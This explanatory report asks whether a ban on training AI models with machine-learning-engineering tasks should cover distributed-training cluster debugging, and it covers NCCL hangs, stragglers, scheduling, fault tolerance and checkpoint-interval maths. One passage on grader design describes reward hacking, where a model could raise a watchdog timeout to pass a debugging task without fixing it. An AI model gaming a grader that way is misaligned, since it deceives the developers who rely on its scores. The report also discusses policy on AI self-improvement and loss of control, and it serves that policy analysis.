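# Distributed-systems and cluster debugging as training tasks for AI agents: should a ban on machine learning engineering tasks cover them?

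## What is the exclusion rule, and why are cluster-debugging tasks a hard case?

Machine learning engineering is the work of building, running and repairing the software that trains AI models. An exclusion rule would forbid developers from using such tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is updated based on its scores. The purpose would be to slow AI self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Many tasks are easy to classify. For example, the rule would cover training a better language model but not filing an expense report.

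Cluster debugging is harder to classify because it is done both by engineers who keep a company's databases available and by those who keep large AI training runs running. A cluster is a group of machines that work together over a fast network, and debugging one means finding out why it has slowed down, stopped or produced errors.

### Two incidents

Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes how a network switch partly failed on 2 November 2020 in a data centre belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites. The switch dropped some traffic but still looked healthy to the servers attached to it, so they kept using it. One of those servers belonged to a group running etcd, a store that keeps critical records consistent across several machines. Machine 1 could no longer reach machine 3, the group's leader, but machine 2 could still reach both. Machine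 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while machine 2 kept voting for machine 3. Elections block all writes, so the store became read-only.

The switch recovered after six minutes, but by then the problem had spread to Cloudflare's databases. The software that managed them used etcd to track which databases were healthy. During the stall it lost track of two primary databases and promoted replicas (standby copies) in their place. A defect then forced a rebuild of every other replica, and for hours the login database handled traffic meant for several machines. The disruption lasted six hours and 33 minutes.

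The other incident happened during a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit data. Large runs use thousands of GPUs, chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. A node is one machine in the cluster and usually holds several GPUs. A rank is one numbered process in the job, usually controlling one GPU. Ranks share results through collective operations, communication steps that every rank in a group must join in the same order. In an all-reduce, for example, the ranks add up their numbers and each receives the total. A job scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which jobs run on which nodes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state, used to restart the job after a failure.

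Suppose one rank stops responding, perhaps because it got stuck loading data. The job doesn't crash, but the other ranks reach the next collective operation and wait. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building and training models, has a watchdog that interrupts the job after ten minutes by default, with an error message that gives almost no clue to the cause. According to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a guide to these hangs that draws on experience at Meta, the rank that first raises the error is rarely the one that caused it. In one case at Meta, a faulty condition in the code let some ranks skip a step in which all of them were supposed to pool their performance measurements, and the rest waited for ranks that had already moved on. According to a Meta talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, even experts can spend hours on one such timeout.

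In both incidents, machines that had to stay in agreement stopped agreeing, and the worst symptoms appeared some distance from the original fault. Read literally, an exclusion rule lets a developer train an AI model on the Cloudflare outage but not on Meta's hung training job. This is awkward because Meta's job was for a recommendation system, software that chooses what to show people, and a better recommendation system does little to help anyone build a more capable AI researcher. It is also awkward because a model trained on the outage might become good at fixing the hang.

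### The four kinds of task at issue

The difficulty arises with four kinds of work:

- Collective-communication failures, in which ranks wait for one another and the job hangs or dies, as at Meta.
- Job scheduling, for example when a job sits in the queue although nodes stand idle, or when the scheduler keeps sending work to a faulty node.
- Fault tolerance, which means arranging for a job to survive the loss of a machine, usually through checkpoints and automatic restarts.
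- Multi-node performance debugging, where the job runs but more slowly than its hardware allows, often because one slow machine holds up all the others.

None of these is unique to AI. *Pretraining LLMs* (Foreman, 2026) was a course at a training programme of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, for people who knew scientific supercomputing but might be new to training language models. Half of it dealt with failures, shared file systems, checkpoints and automatic restarts. But its stated aim was to get the best possible model out of each GPU-hour, which is the sort of aim an exclusion rule is meant to hinder.

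### How a task becomes training

An agentic task is one in which a model takes many steps with tools, such as running commands and reading logs, to reach a goal. For an early 2026 piece on how developers train models on such tasks, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their supplier startups. Training takes place in an environment, which consists of the actions open to the model and the surroundings they affect, such as a file system or a simulated application. Each task adds a prompt, which sets an objective, and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the attempt. Developers then use the scores to update the model's weights.

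A task modelled on the hung training job might have a stalled job running across a handful of software containers that stand in for nodes. The model is told to find the cause and get the job moving. It reads logs, inspects processes, edits the code and restarts the job, and the grader checks whether the job finishes with the right output. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts and two succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is about 0.03. Algorithms such as GRPO compare attempts at the same task, so each success counts as 0.97 above average and each failure as 0.03 below it, before any rescaling. The update makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely. If all 64 attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, the model would have learned nothing from the comparison. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of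 at least 2 to 3 percent, and one interviewee might discard a task once the rate reached about 70 percent.

The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work. An obvious way to do this in a cluster task is to lengthen the watchdog's time limit so that no error appears before the grader checks for one. This would seldom help in a real cluster, because almost all of the timeouts at Meta came from ranks that were out of sync, and waiting longer doesn't resynchronize them. A usable grader has to check that the job makes progress, which requires knowing how training jobs behave.

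Developers can also use the same environment as a benchmark, or collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. An exclusion rule that mentions only reinforcement learning would still allow supervised fine-tuning. Suppliers could not easily police this either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be pretty hard to say how customers divide their use between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

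Specialised startups and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge build many of the environments. AI developers also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they have the expertise in fields like AI research. The tasks that an exclusion rule targets are therefore among the least likely to appear in a sales contract.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Bespoke Labs, a startup that builds environments, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).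 At the usual price per task, a thousand cluster-debugging tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, not counting the computing time to train on them. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, so cost will not determine whether a large developer trains on these tasks.

Companies already build or seek training environments on both sides of the proposed line. SemiAnalysis lists terminals for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, among the environments that companies have built. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has offered bounties for environments that include AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The training described in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) is a very clear target for an exclusion rule. The paper reports that agents built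 on weaker models, after reinforcement learning on machine learning engineering tasks, could outperform agents built on much larger models that did not learn from experience.

### Why single out AI research?

A model that is skilled at AI research and development might speed up the creation of the next model, which might then be even better at the same work. Most other skills don't have this effect. The philosopher William MacAskill describes this worry in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate AI research and development. Systems that people can control would soon be followed by systems that they might not be able to control, society would have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive.

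This concern has spread well beyond philosophers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. IFP, a think tank, examined their letter and judged the risks plausible and serious enough to justify preparation, but found that nobody understands well how much automation would accelerate development. It left open which research and development activities a pacing policy should cover. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions" driven by automated AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

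Cluster debugging may be part of the ability that these people fear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a leading model into research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting them, and engineering, which includes setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Cluster debugging falls under engineering, and AI systems already do some of it. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI is incremental: developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, repair work is part of how the field advances, and a rule that ignored it would leave out part of that process. But repairing a run does not involve choosing which idea to test, and faster repairs speed up progress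 only to the extent that training runs lose time to failures.

### MacAskill's proposal and the missing bright line

MacAskill would give an international project a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions. A run must use more than a set amount of computation, and it must aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

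MacAskill offers two ways to put this into law. The law could require companies to get permission for any run above the threshold. They would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. Alternatively, the law could have no permission process and ban making any model above the threshold that meaningfully improves such automation. He considers requiring permission more restrictive and the outright ban riskier.

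MacAskill anticipates the complaint that nobody can say exactly which capabilities the law forbids. He replies that financial fraud is illegal even though the law cannot list every condition under which it occurs. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs of this size, so inspectors could audit models at intervals during training or even work inside the companies. Violators would risk jail or losing the right to train models, while law-abiding companies could still earn large profits. The note does not define AI that can meaningfully do AI research and development on its own. One reader commented that it would be rather difficult to draw a bright line around such AI, and asked whether MacAskill had seen any outline of a definition.

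MacAskill does not discuss cluster debugging, and the comparison with fraud helps only partly there. In a fraud case, a court can ask whether somebody lied. But a developer that trains a model on network faults and scheduler errors may openly sell it to cloud companies and hospitals and also use it to keep its own training runs going, so asking whether the developer lied would not distinguish the two uses. Whether MacAskill's wording covers a training run depends on the run's aim, which is hard to infer from a set of debugging tasks. His inspectors would have more evidence, since they could test the finished model and watch what the company did with it, but they would then be judging a capability rather than a choice of training tasks.

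### Three measures that are easy to confuse

An exclusion rule withholds training tasks. It restricts what a developer does while making a model, but does not guarantee any limit on what the model can do afterwards. A related practice is to remove dangerous material from the text a model first trains on. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls such techniques promising but notes a trade-off with usefulness, since strong coding ability, for example, helps both honest programmers and attackers. Withholding may also have only a temporary effect. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that it delays a skill, which models later regain with less data as they improve.

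Refusing user requests is a different measure, because the model may have the skill and still decline to use it. In June 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's decision to limit how well Claude helps with requests aimed at building leading language models, including requests about distributed training infrastructure. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, wants AI systems to refuse such work of their own accord. But a restriction on customers need not apply to the developer's own staff, who are best placed to use the skill to build a better model.

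A capability ban applies to any model that has the capability, however the model acquired it. MacAskill's outright illegality is one such ban. Suppose a model trained on thousands of simulated database outages, but never on a training job, can find the rank that stalled Meta's job. Its developer has obeyed the exclusion rule. A refusal policy might stop the model from helping a customer with the repair. Under a capability ban, the developer could be breaking the law if the skill contributes enough to automating AI research.

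## What does an engineer do when a training cluster fails?

What cluster debugging involves determines whether an exclusion rule could separate it from ordinary operations. Much of the work is comparing machines. All the machines in a training job should be doing matching work at the same time, so the engineer looks for the one that did something different and works out why.

### Collective failures

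Training jobs on NVIDIA hardware usually communicate through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations between GPUs. Ranks that exchange data form a process group. PyTorch's formal rule for matching order is that the i-th operation one rank issues in a group must match the i-th operation every other rank issues in that group. The data must also be compatible, so if one rank contributes a million numbers to an all-reduce, the others must each contribute a million numbers of the same type.

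NCCL does not check whether the ranks follow this rule. When a rank calls an all-reduce, its GPU sends data to its neighbours and waits for theirs. If a neighbour never makes the call, the data never arrives and the GPU keeps waiting. A missing neighbour looks the same as a slow one, so the GPU could never safely report an error.

To end this wait, PyTorch's watchdog puts a marker before and after each operation, periodically checks whether the GPU has passed the second one, and raises an alarm if it hasn't within a time limit. The alarm comes late, partly because the limit must allow for slow but healthy operations, and partly because the ranks may have diverged some time before anything got stuck.

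This design also explains why the timeout error tends to come from a rank that didn't cause the failure. The watchdog times only operations that a rank has issued, so it reports timeouts on the ranks that joined the all-reduce and not on the one that never joined. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them, also notes that the rank that times out can be fully functional. The error includes a stack trace, a list of the functions that a program was running, but the trace covers the watchdog rather than the training code.

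Most of these timeouts start on the CPU side, where ordinary program code decides what to send to the GPU. PyTorch's engineers broke down the causes for four training frameworks at Meta, three for recommendation systems and one for language models. CPU-side problems caused more than 60 percent of timeouts in every framework, while network and hardware faults caused 20 to 30 percent. In a typical CPU-side case, one rank runs out of data an iteration early and leaves the training loop while the others wait for it. In another, the code catches an error on one rank and carries on, skipping an operation that the other ranks perform.

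PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps a rolling log of recent operations on each rank. Each entry contains the operation's type, its sequence number within the process group, the type and size of its data, and the stack trace of the code that issued it. The entry also shows whether the operation had only been scheduled by the CPU, had started on the GPU, or had completed. When one rank times out, PyTorch signals the others over a separate connection so that even a hung rank writes its log to storage.

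A companion tool lines up the logs and lists the mismatches, which narrow down the cause. Data sizes that differ between ranks suggest a misconfigured operation. A missing rank suggests that its CPU is stuck or that it took a different path through the code. If every rank started an operation and none finished it, the network is a likely cause. Flight Recorder does not show what each CPU was doing when the job stalled, so engineers often combine it with a tool such as py-spy, which shows the functions a Python program is running.

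*Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes a typical investigation at Meta. A job has failed during an all-reduce, and the engineer has logs from every rank.

1. *Group the ranks.* Most ranks were waiting at operation 812. A handful were still at 811, and one had stopped issuing operations. The CPU queues work ahead of the GPU, so ranks can show different numbers even when all their GPUs are stuck. The stopped rank's stack trace puts it in a different phase of the training step from the others.
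2. *Walk back to the earliest mismatch.* The engineer reads backwards from 812 to find where the ranks last agreed. They agree up to one training step. In the next, the stopped rank never reaches the point where ranks combine their gradients, the adjustments that each has calculated for the model's weights. Operation 812 was only where the other ranks got stuck.
3. *Find the branch in the code.* The stack traces lead to the function that runs a training step. It contains a condition that makes a rank return early, such as a rule for ending training or a handler for errors. The condition depends on something local to the rank, so it was true on one rank and false on the rest.
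4. *Make the decision identical on every rank.* One rank can decide and broadcast the result, or the ranks can pool their votes so that if one stops, all stop. The engineer also adds a check that fails immediately if the ranks ever disagree, so that a repeat produces a clear error instead of a long hang.

If the stopped rank had instead been waiting for a slow disk, the logs could have looked similar at first, but the fix would have been in the storage system. Most of the skill is in telling these two cases apart. Liu and colleagues now give much of the mechanical work to an AI agent, but a person would follow the same steps. Their example is a composite, so it shows how the method works but not how often it succeeds.

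### Performance debugging

A slowdown can be harder to find than a hang because the job keeps running and raises no error. *MEGATRACE* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues) describes a job on 4,096 GPUs in which a temporary software problem slowed a single GPU. Training throughput fell from 404 to 330 teraflops, or 18 percent, equivalent to switching off about 750 of the GPUs. Operators spent several hours finding the slow GPU by bisection, repeatedly splitting the machines into halves and testing each half.

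One slow rank, called a straggler, can delay the others because they depend on its data. Suppose four ranks pass data around a ring and rank 0 is slow. Rank 1 waits for rank 0, rank 2 waits for rank 1, and all four finish late at about the same time. A chart of when each operation began and ended would show four slow ranks. In a large job, each rank also belongs to several process groups, so the delay spreads from one group to the next.

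**Mycroft.** Engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built Mycroft to track progress within each operation (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). NCCL cuts data into small chunks, and Mycroft counts how many the GPU has prepared, how many the network card has sent and how many have been confirmed as delivered. If the GPU has prepared more than the card has sent, the fault probably lies in the network card or in a receiver that isn't ready. If all three counts are equal and have stopped rising, the GPU is the more likely cause. Mycroft monitors at most ten ranks per job, because trouble on one rank soon reaches the rest. It starts a full diagnosis if operations stop completing, throughput halves or the gap between operations doubles.

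*CCL-D* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group that counts the sends and receives on each GPU. When a job hangs, the system first checks for a rank whose operation counter did not advance, which means that rank never entered the operation. If all ranks entered but only some are stuck, the ones that aren't stuck ran a mismatched operation. If all are stuck, the likely cause is hardware, and the system picks out the rank with the fewest sends and receives.

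For a slowdown, CCL-D compares how long the ranks spent in the same operation:

P = (T_max − T_min) / (T_max − T_base)

T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest times that any rank spent, and T_base is the normal time. Suppose an operation normally takes 10 milliseconds and the longest time is 50. If the shortest time is 12, P is 38/40, or 0.95. The rank with the shortest time arrived late while the others waited, so the delay came from its earlier computation. If the shortest time is 48, P is 2/40, or 0.05. Every rank was slow once the operation began, which suggests a network problem. CCL-D treats values between about 0.4 and 0.6 as a mixture of the two causes.

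**FLARE.** Some slowdowns are present from a job's first step, so engineers see no sudden drop in speed. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 78 of these over three months on a cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs at Ant Group, usually caused by software changes, along with 57 sudden slowdowns, usually caused by hardware. One signal FLARE uses is the time between the CPU issuing a piece of work and the GPU starting it. In a healthy job, the CPU runs well ahead of the GPU, so work waits in a queue. If something keeps interrupting the CPU, the GPU catches up and starts each piece almost at once. FLARE therefore compares the waits with records from healthy jobs and treats unusually short ones as a sign of trouble.

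The regressions that FLARE found took varying amounts of machine learning knowledge to fix. In one job on 256 GPUs, a developer had left a profiling timer switched on. Turning it off, which many software engineers could have done, raised utilisation (the share of the hardware's theoretical capacity in use) from 41.4 to 42.5 percent. In another job, a team had moved a model to a different training framework, which left it with a matrix 8,484 numbers wide, a poor fit for the GPU's arithmetic units. Padding the matrix to 8,512 raised utilisation from 27 to 36 percent, but that fix required knowing how GPUs multiply matrices.

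A slow rank doesn't always slow the job. When ranks handle successive stages of a model, some have idle gaps that can absorb a delay. Jiao and colleagues' system, MegaTrace, therefore maps the dependencies between computations and looks for delays only along the chain that determines when the step finishes.

| System | Where it ran | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Mycroft (Deng and colleagues) | ByteDance jobs, from more than 128 GPUs to tens of thousands | Detected 90% of stalls within 15 seconds; identified the suspect GPU within 20 seconds in 60% of cases |
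| CCL-D (Gu and colleagues) | Ant Group jobs on 16 to 4,000 GPUs | Average diagnosis time fell from 47 hours to 6 minutes for hangs and from 74 hours to 2 minutes for slowdowns |
| FLARE (Cui and colleagues) | Ant Group cluster with 6,000 GPUs | 9 of 11 flagged regressions were real; in a separate 16-GPU test, located hangs in 29 to 309 seconds |
| MegaTrace (Jiao and colleagues) | Test cluster with 256 eight-GPU servers, and two production clusters | On deliberately injected slowdowns, scored 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy (F1), against 0.93 for the best rival |

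The speed-ups are large, but the evidence behind them is uneven. CCL-D's comparison covers one month before and one month after, with only eight cases that people diagnosed by hand. Only three of CCL-D's 36 cases involved more than 2,048 GPUs. Deng and colleagues could not measure Mycroft's false alarms in production because nobody could establish the true cause of every problem. FLARE's result is easier to trust because people labelled the 113 jobs independently, but those jobs came from a single week.

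Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even after a GPU has been identified as the source of a failure, finding the underlying hardware fault or software bug often takes other tools or a person.

### Job scheduling

All the ranks of a training job have to start together, because none can get past the first collective operation without the others. An ordinary scheduler doesn't guarantee this. Kubernetes' documentation page *PodGroup Scheduling* explains that the standard scheduler places pods, its basic units of work, one at a time. If ten nodes are free and two jobs each need eight, the scheduler might give five to each. Neither job could then start, but both would keep their nodes.

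The remedy is gang scheduling, which places all of a job's pods or none of them. The scheduler takes a snapshot of the cluster and looks for room for the whole group. If it finds none, the group returns to the queue without holding any nodes. This feature reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). When the pods in a group have different requirements, the scheduler may still overlook an arrangement that works, because it tries the pods in a fixed order.

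A job can also wait while many GPUs are idle, because the free ones are scattered across nodes. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) calls this node fragmentation. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) gives the exact condition. If a cluster has N nodes, and the running jobs occupy N₁ of them but could fit into N₂, then a job that needs w empty nodes waits unnecessarily whenever N − N₁ < w ≤ N − N₂. For example, in a cluster of 100 nodes with eight GPUs each, the running jobs might occupy 90 nodes but be able to fit into 80. A job that needs 15 empty nodes then cannot start, although it needs only 120 GPUs and at least 160 are free.

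The engineer can pack small jobs more tightly, but moving a running job usually means stopping and restarting it. Some fragmentation is also unavoidable. Two processes that need five GPUs each cannot share an eight-GPU node, so each needs its own node and leaves three GPUs free.

The location of the GPUs matters as well as their number. In the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the eight GPUs in a server shared a very fast connection, and each group of 20 servers shared a set of network switches. Traffic between groups had to cross another layer of the network. Topology-aware placement puts the ranks that exchange the most data close together. Kubernetes 1.37 lets an engineer require, for example, that a whole job stay in one zone of a data centre and that all its workers sit in one rack. If the rule is too strict, the job can be left waiting for a rack that never becomes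 free.

Scheduling bugs often cause symptoms outside the scheduler. Kubernetes 1.36 let users mark a job so that the scheduler would evict either all of its pods or none. But when a single urgent pod needed space, the scheduler ignored the mark and could evict just one, a bug that version 1.37 fixed. In a training job, the remaining ranks would then wait at their next collective operation, and an engineer who looked only at the watchdog error might start by investigating the network.

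Other faults appear only at scale. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of AI models, describes a scheduling system that made room for urgent jobs by emptying entire nodes, which sent unrelated jobs back to the queue. The system also relied on etcd, the same kind of store that failed in the Cloudflare outage. Under heavy load, etcd responded so slowly that placing a job took tens of minutes. The developers switched to another database and wrote a scheduler that evicts jobs in a way that displaces as little work as possible.

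An engineer with a stuck job usually starts with the reason the scheduler gives. Kubernetes reports different reasons for a group of pods that doesn't fit and for an internal scheduler error. If the group doesn't fit, the engineer compares the number of free GPUs with the number of completely free nodes, then checks for nodes that are out of service and placement rules that no part of the cluster can satisfy. The engineer can do most of this without knowing what the job computes.

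### Fault tolerance

Large training runs use so much hardware that some of it will fail, so engineers set up the job to recover automatically. The system usually detects the fault, isolates the bad node, replaces it and restarts the job from a checkpoint.

The Meta clusters checked every node every five minutes for problems such as an unreachable GPU, a broken network link or a memory error that the hardware could not correct. After a serious failure, the scheduler immediately removed the node and rescheduled its jobs; after a milder one, it let the current job end before removing the node. The checks overlapped so that one might catch what another missed, and a node that stopped responding also counted as failed. Overly sensitive checks would keep removing working nodes, so Meta tuned them until a check failed during fewer than 1 percent of successful jobs.

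Unless engineers isolate the bad node, a restarted job may land on it and fail again. Kokolis and colleagues call this a restart loop, and they aimed to prevent any bad node from causing a second job failure. Isolating a node is difficult when its fault comes and goes. In one case at ByteDance, a defective GPU stalled every rank almost simultaneously, and the job failed ten minutes later without any evidence of which machine was at fault. The first round of tests found nothing. Engineers reproduced the problem only after training GPT-2, a small language model, on several of the machines for more than six hours.

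The job then needs a replacement node. Some operators keep spare nodes idle so that a large job doesn't have to queue for one. Without spares, the scheduler has to wait for a free node or evict a less urgent job. Idle spares cost money, so how many to keep depends on how often nodes fail.

Finally the job loads its last checkpoint and repeats whatever work it had done since. Meta's scheduler resubmitted failed jobs automatically, but the training program had to save and restore its own state. That state includes the model's weights, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its adjustments, and the job's place in the training data. If the program doesn't restore its place, the job restarts without any error and trains on some data twice. An engineer who tests recovery therefore has to check both that the job restarts and that training continues as it would have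 without the failure.

Silent data corruption can go undetected through every step of this sequence. A faulty chip occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The job keeps running at normal speed, and the node can pass its health checks. Comparing ranks may not help either. If the wrong number enters an all-reduce, every rank receives the same wrong total, so the ranks still match even though the error affects the model's training.

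The first visible sign of a faulty chip may be a jump in the training loss, the measure of the model's error, but bad data or a poorly chosen setting can cause the same jump. To find the chip, engineers can run an identical calculation on several machines and look for one that gives a different answer. This works only if the calculation is exactly repeatable. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits even on working hardware. A faulty chip may also pass the test because it fails only at certain temperatures or on certain inputs.

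Recovery is uncertain even after the engineer has found the chip. Every checkpoint saved since the first wrong number may be corrupted, so restarting from the latest one could preserve the error. The engineer has to estimate when the corruption began and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or judge that the error was too small to matter and let the run continue.

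## How much does this work limit large training runs?

People who call infrastructure debugging a bottleneck may mean that failures waste machine time, limit the size of a training run, or take up the time of a few experts. Published figures support these claims to different degrees. The usual measure of wasted machine time is effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress that is not later lost.

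### Lost machine time

The best-known figures on interruptions come from Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the run for the largest model stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to settings and data, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected stops. Even so, more than 90 percent of the elapsed time went to useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

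Better debugging could have saved at most 5.4 days, or ten percent of the 54 days, even if it had prevented every interruption. Some of that time went to planned maintenance and saving checkpoints, which debugging would not have removed.

Later runs lost less time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that detects failures and restarts jobs automatically. It reached an effective training time of up to 97 percent in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3 used. Companies tend to publish such figures for runs that went well, so the industry as a whole probably does worse.

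Effective training time also doesn't account for slowdowns, so a job that runs at half speed for a week without stopping can still score 100 percent. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured the time lost to slowdowns in 3,079 language model training jobs at ByteDance, all on at least 128 GPUs, from January to May 2024. They recorded how long each operation took, then simulated the same job with comparable operations all taking the same time. If S is the actual duration divided by the simulated one, the share of GPU time wasted is 1 − 1/S. A job that takes 1.25 times the simulated duration therefore wastes 20 percent of its GPU time.

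Stragglers slowed 42.5 percent of the jobs by at least 10 percent and wasted 10.4 percent of all the GPU-hours in the study. That is several times the share lost to interruptions in ByteRobust's best run, but engineers could not have recovered all of it, because the estimate compares each job with an ideal one that has no stragglers. Stragglers did not clearly slow larger jobs more. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ByteDance's on-call team watches the largest jobs closely and optimises them better.

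Broken machines caused little of this waste. Problems with individual workers explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7 percent of the straggling jobs, although those jobs ran about three times slower than they should have. More often, developers had divided the model unevenly, so the GPUs handling its last layers had extra work. Differences in text length were another common cause, because part of a language model's computation grows with the square of a text's length. A batch with one text of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) can take 32 times as much of that computation as a batch with 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

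Fixing such problems takes knowledge of the model, and experience with databases or web servers would help little. In one test job, dividing the layers by hand made training 9.9 percent faster. The causes may differ elsewhere, because ByteDance's network had spare capacity. Congestion can be a serious problem on busier networks. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on a communication library, cites evidence that the resulting slowdowns last 72 minutes on average.

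Performance work can bring larger gains than preventing interruptions. Two production runs at ByteDance became 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient because engineers kept improving the code while the models trained. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new communication library at Meta cut the time per training step by up to 12 percent for the Llama 4 models. Raising effective training time from 90 to 100 percent makes a run only 1.11 times as fast. However, much of the performance work was new engineering, and these figures do not separate it from debugging.

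### A limit on the size of a run

Interruptions become more expensive as clusters grow, because every added GPU is another part that can stop the whole job. If GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate, the average time between failures is

M = m / N

where m is the average time between failures for one GPU and N is the number of GPUs. Llama 3's 54 days contain 77,760 minutes, so 419 unexpected interruptions work out at one every 186 minutes. On 100,000 GPUs the same rate gives 186 × 16,384 / 100,000, or one every 30 minutes. A million GPUs would fail every three minutes.

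Real failure rates vary a good deal between clusters and do not always rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for handling interruptions, quotes Meta figures of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 run. That run had 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. At the largest scale, failures were more frequent than proportional scaling would predict. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, assuming eight GPUs to a server, but Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. The larger cluster spanned several buildings, which may be part of the reason.

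#### How often to save

Each failure costs the job whatever it has done since its last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss but spends more time on saving. Let C be the time lost to each save, T the time between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving costs C/T. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two saves, so repeated work costs T/(2M). The total is

C/T + T/(2M)

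Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives −C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, and therefore

T = √(2CM)

This is the Young-Daly formula, a standard result from scientific supercomputing. At the best interval, saving and redoing lost work take equal amounts of time, and together they take up a fraction √(2C/M) of the run. With a one-minute save and a failure every 186 minutes, the job should save about every 19 minutes (√372) and would lose about 10 percent of its time. The table gives the same calculation for faster saves and a larger cluster.

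| Time lost to each save | 16,384 GPUs, failure every 186 minutes | 100,000 GPUs, failure every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Save every 19 minutes; cost 10% | Save every 8 minutes; cost 26% |
| 2.5 seconds | Save every 4 minutes; cost 2% | Save every 1.6 minutes; cost 5% |
| 0.04 seconds | Save every 30 seconds; cost 0.3% | Save every 12 seconds; cost 0.7% |

The percentages compare lost time with useful computing time, so at 26 percent the job loses about a fifth of its elapsed time. Lost time grows with the square root of the time each save takes, so saving 100 times faster cuts it by a factor of ten. The 2.5-second figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3 in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*. The 0.04-second figure is the longest pause that Wan and colleagues measured with ByteRobust, which copies each GPU's state to ordinary memory on its own and other machines while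 training continues. A training step at Meta's largest scale takes about 20 seconds, so a job there couldn't usefully save every 12 seconds, but it would still lose less than 1 percent by saving after every step.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and arrive at a constant rate, that training pauses for every save, and that saving takes much less time than the gap between failures. It also leaves out restart time. This omission matters little on 16,384 GPUs, where a ten-minute restart every 186 minutes takes up about 5 percent of the time. On 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 30 minutes, the same restart takes up 33 percent, and saving checkpoints faster does not reduce that share.

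#### What happened at 100,000 GPUs

At Meta, restarting a whole job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after considerable work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart left eight minutes for training, an effective training time of 44 percent. The true figure could have been lower, because this calculation doesn't include repeated work.

Finding the faulty GPU accounted for little of the ten minutes. Getting a replacement from Meta's cloud could take five minutes, though Meta shortened this by keeping spare machines ready. Reconnecting the GPUs to one another then took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with a version of NCCL that Meta had modified to start faster. The first training step after a restart took several more minutes. An engineer or AI agent that identified every fault instantly would therefore have saved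 only a little of the lost time.

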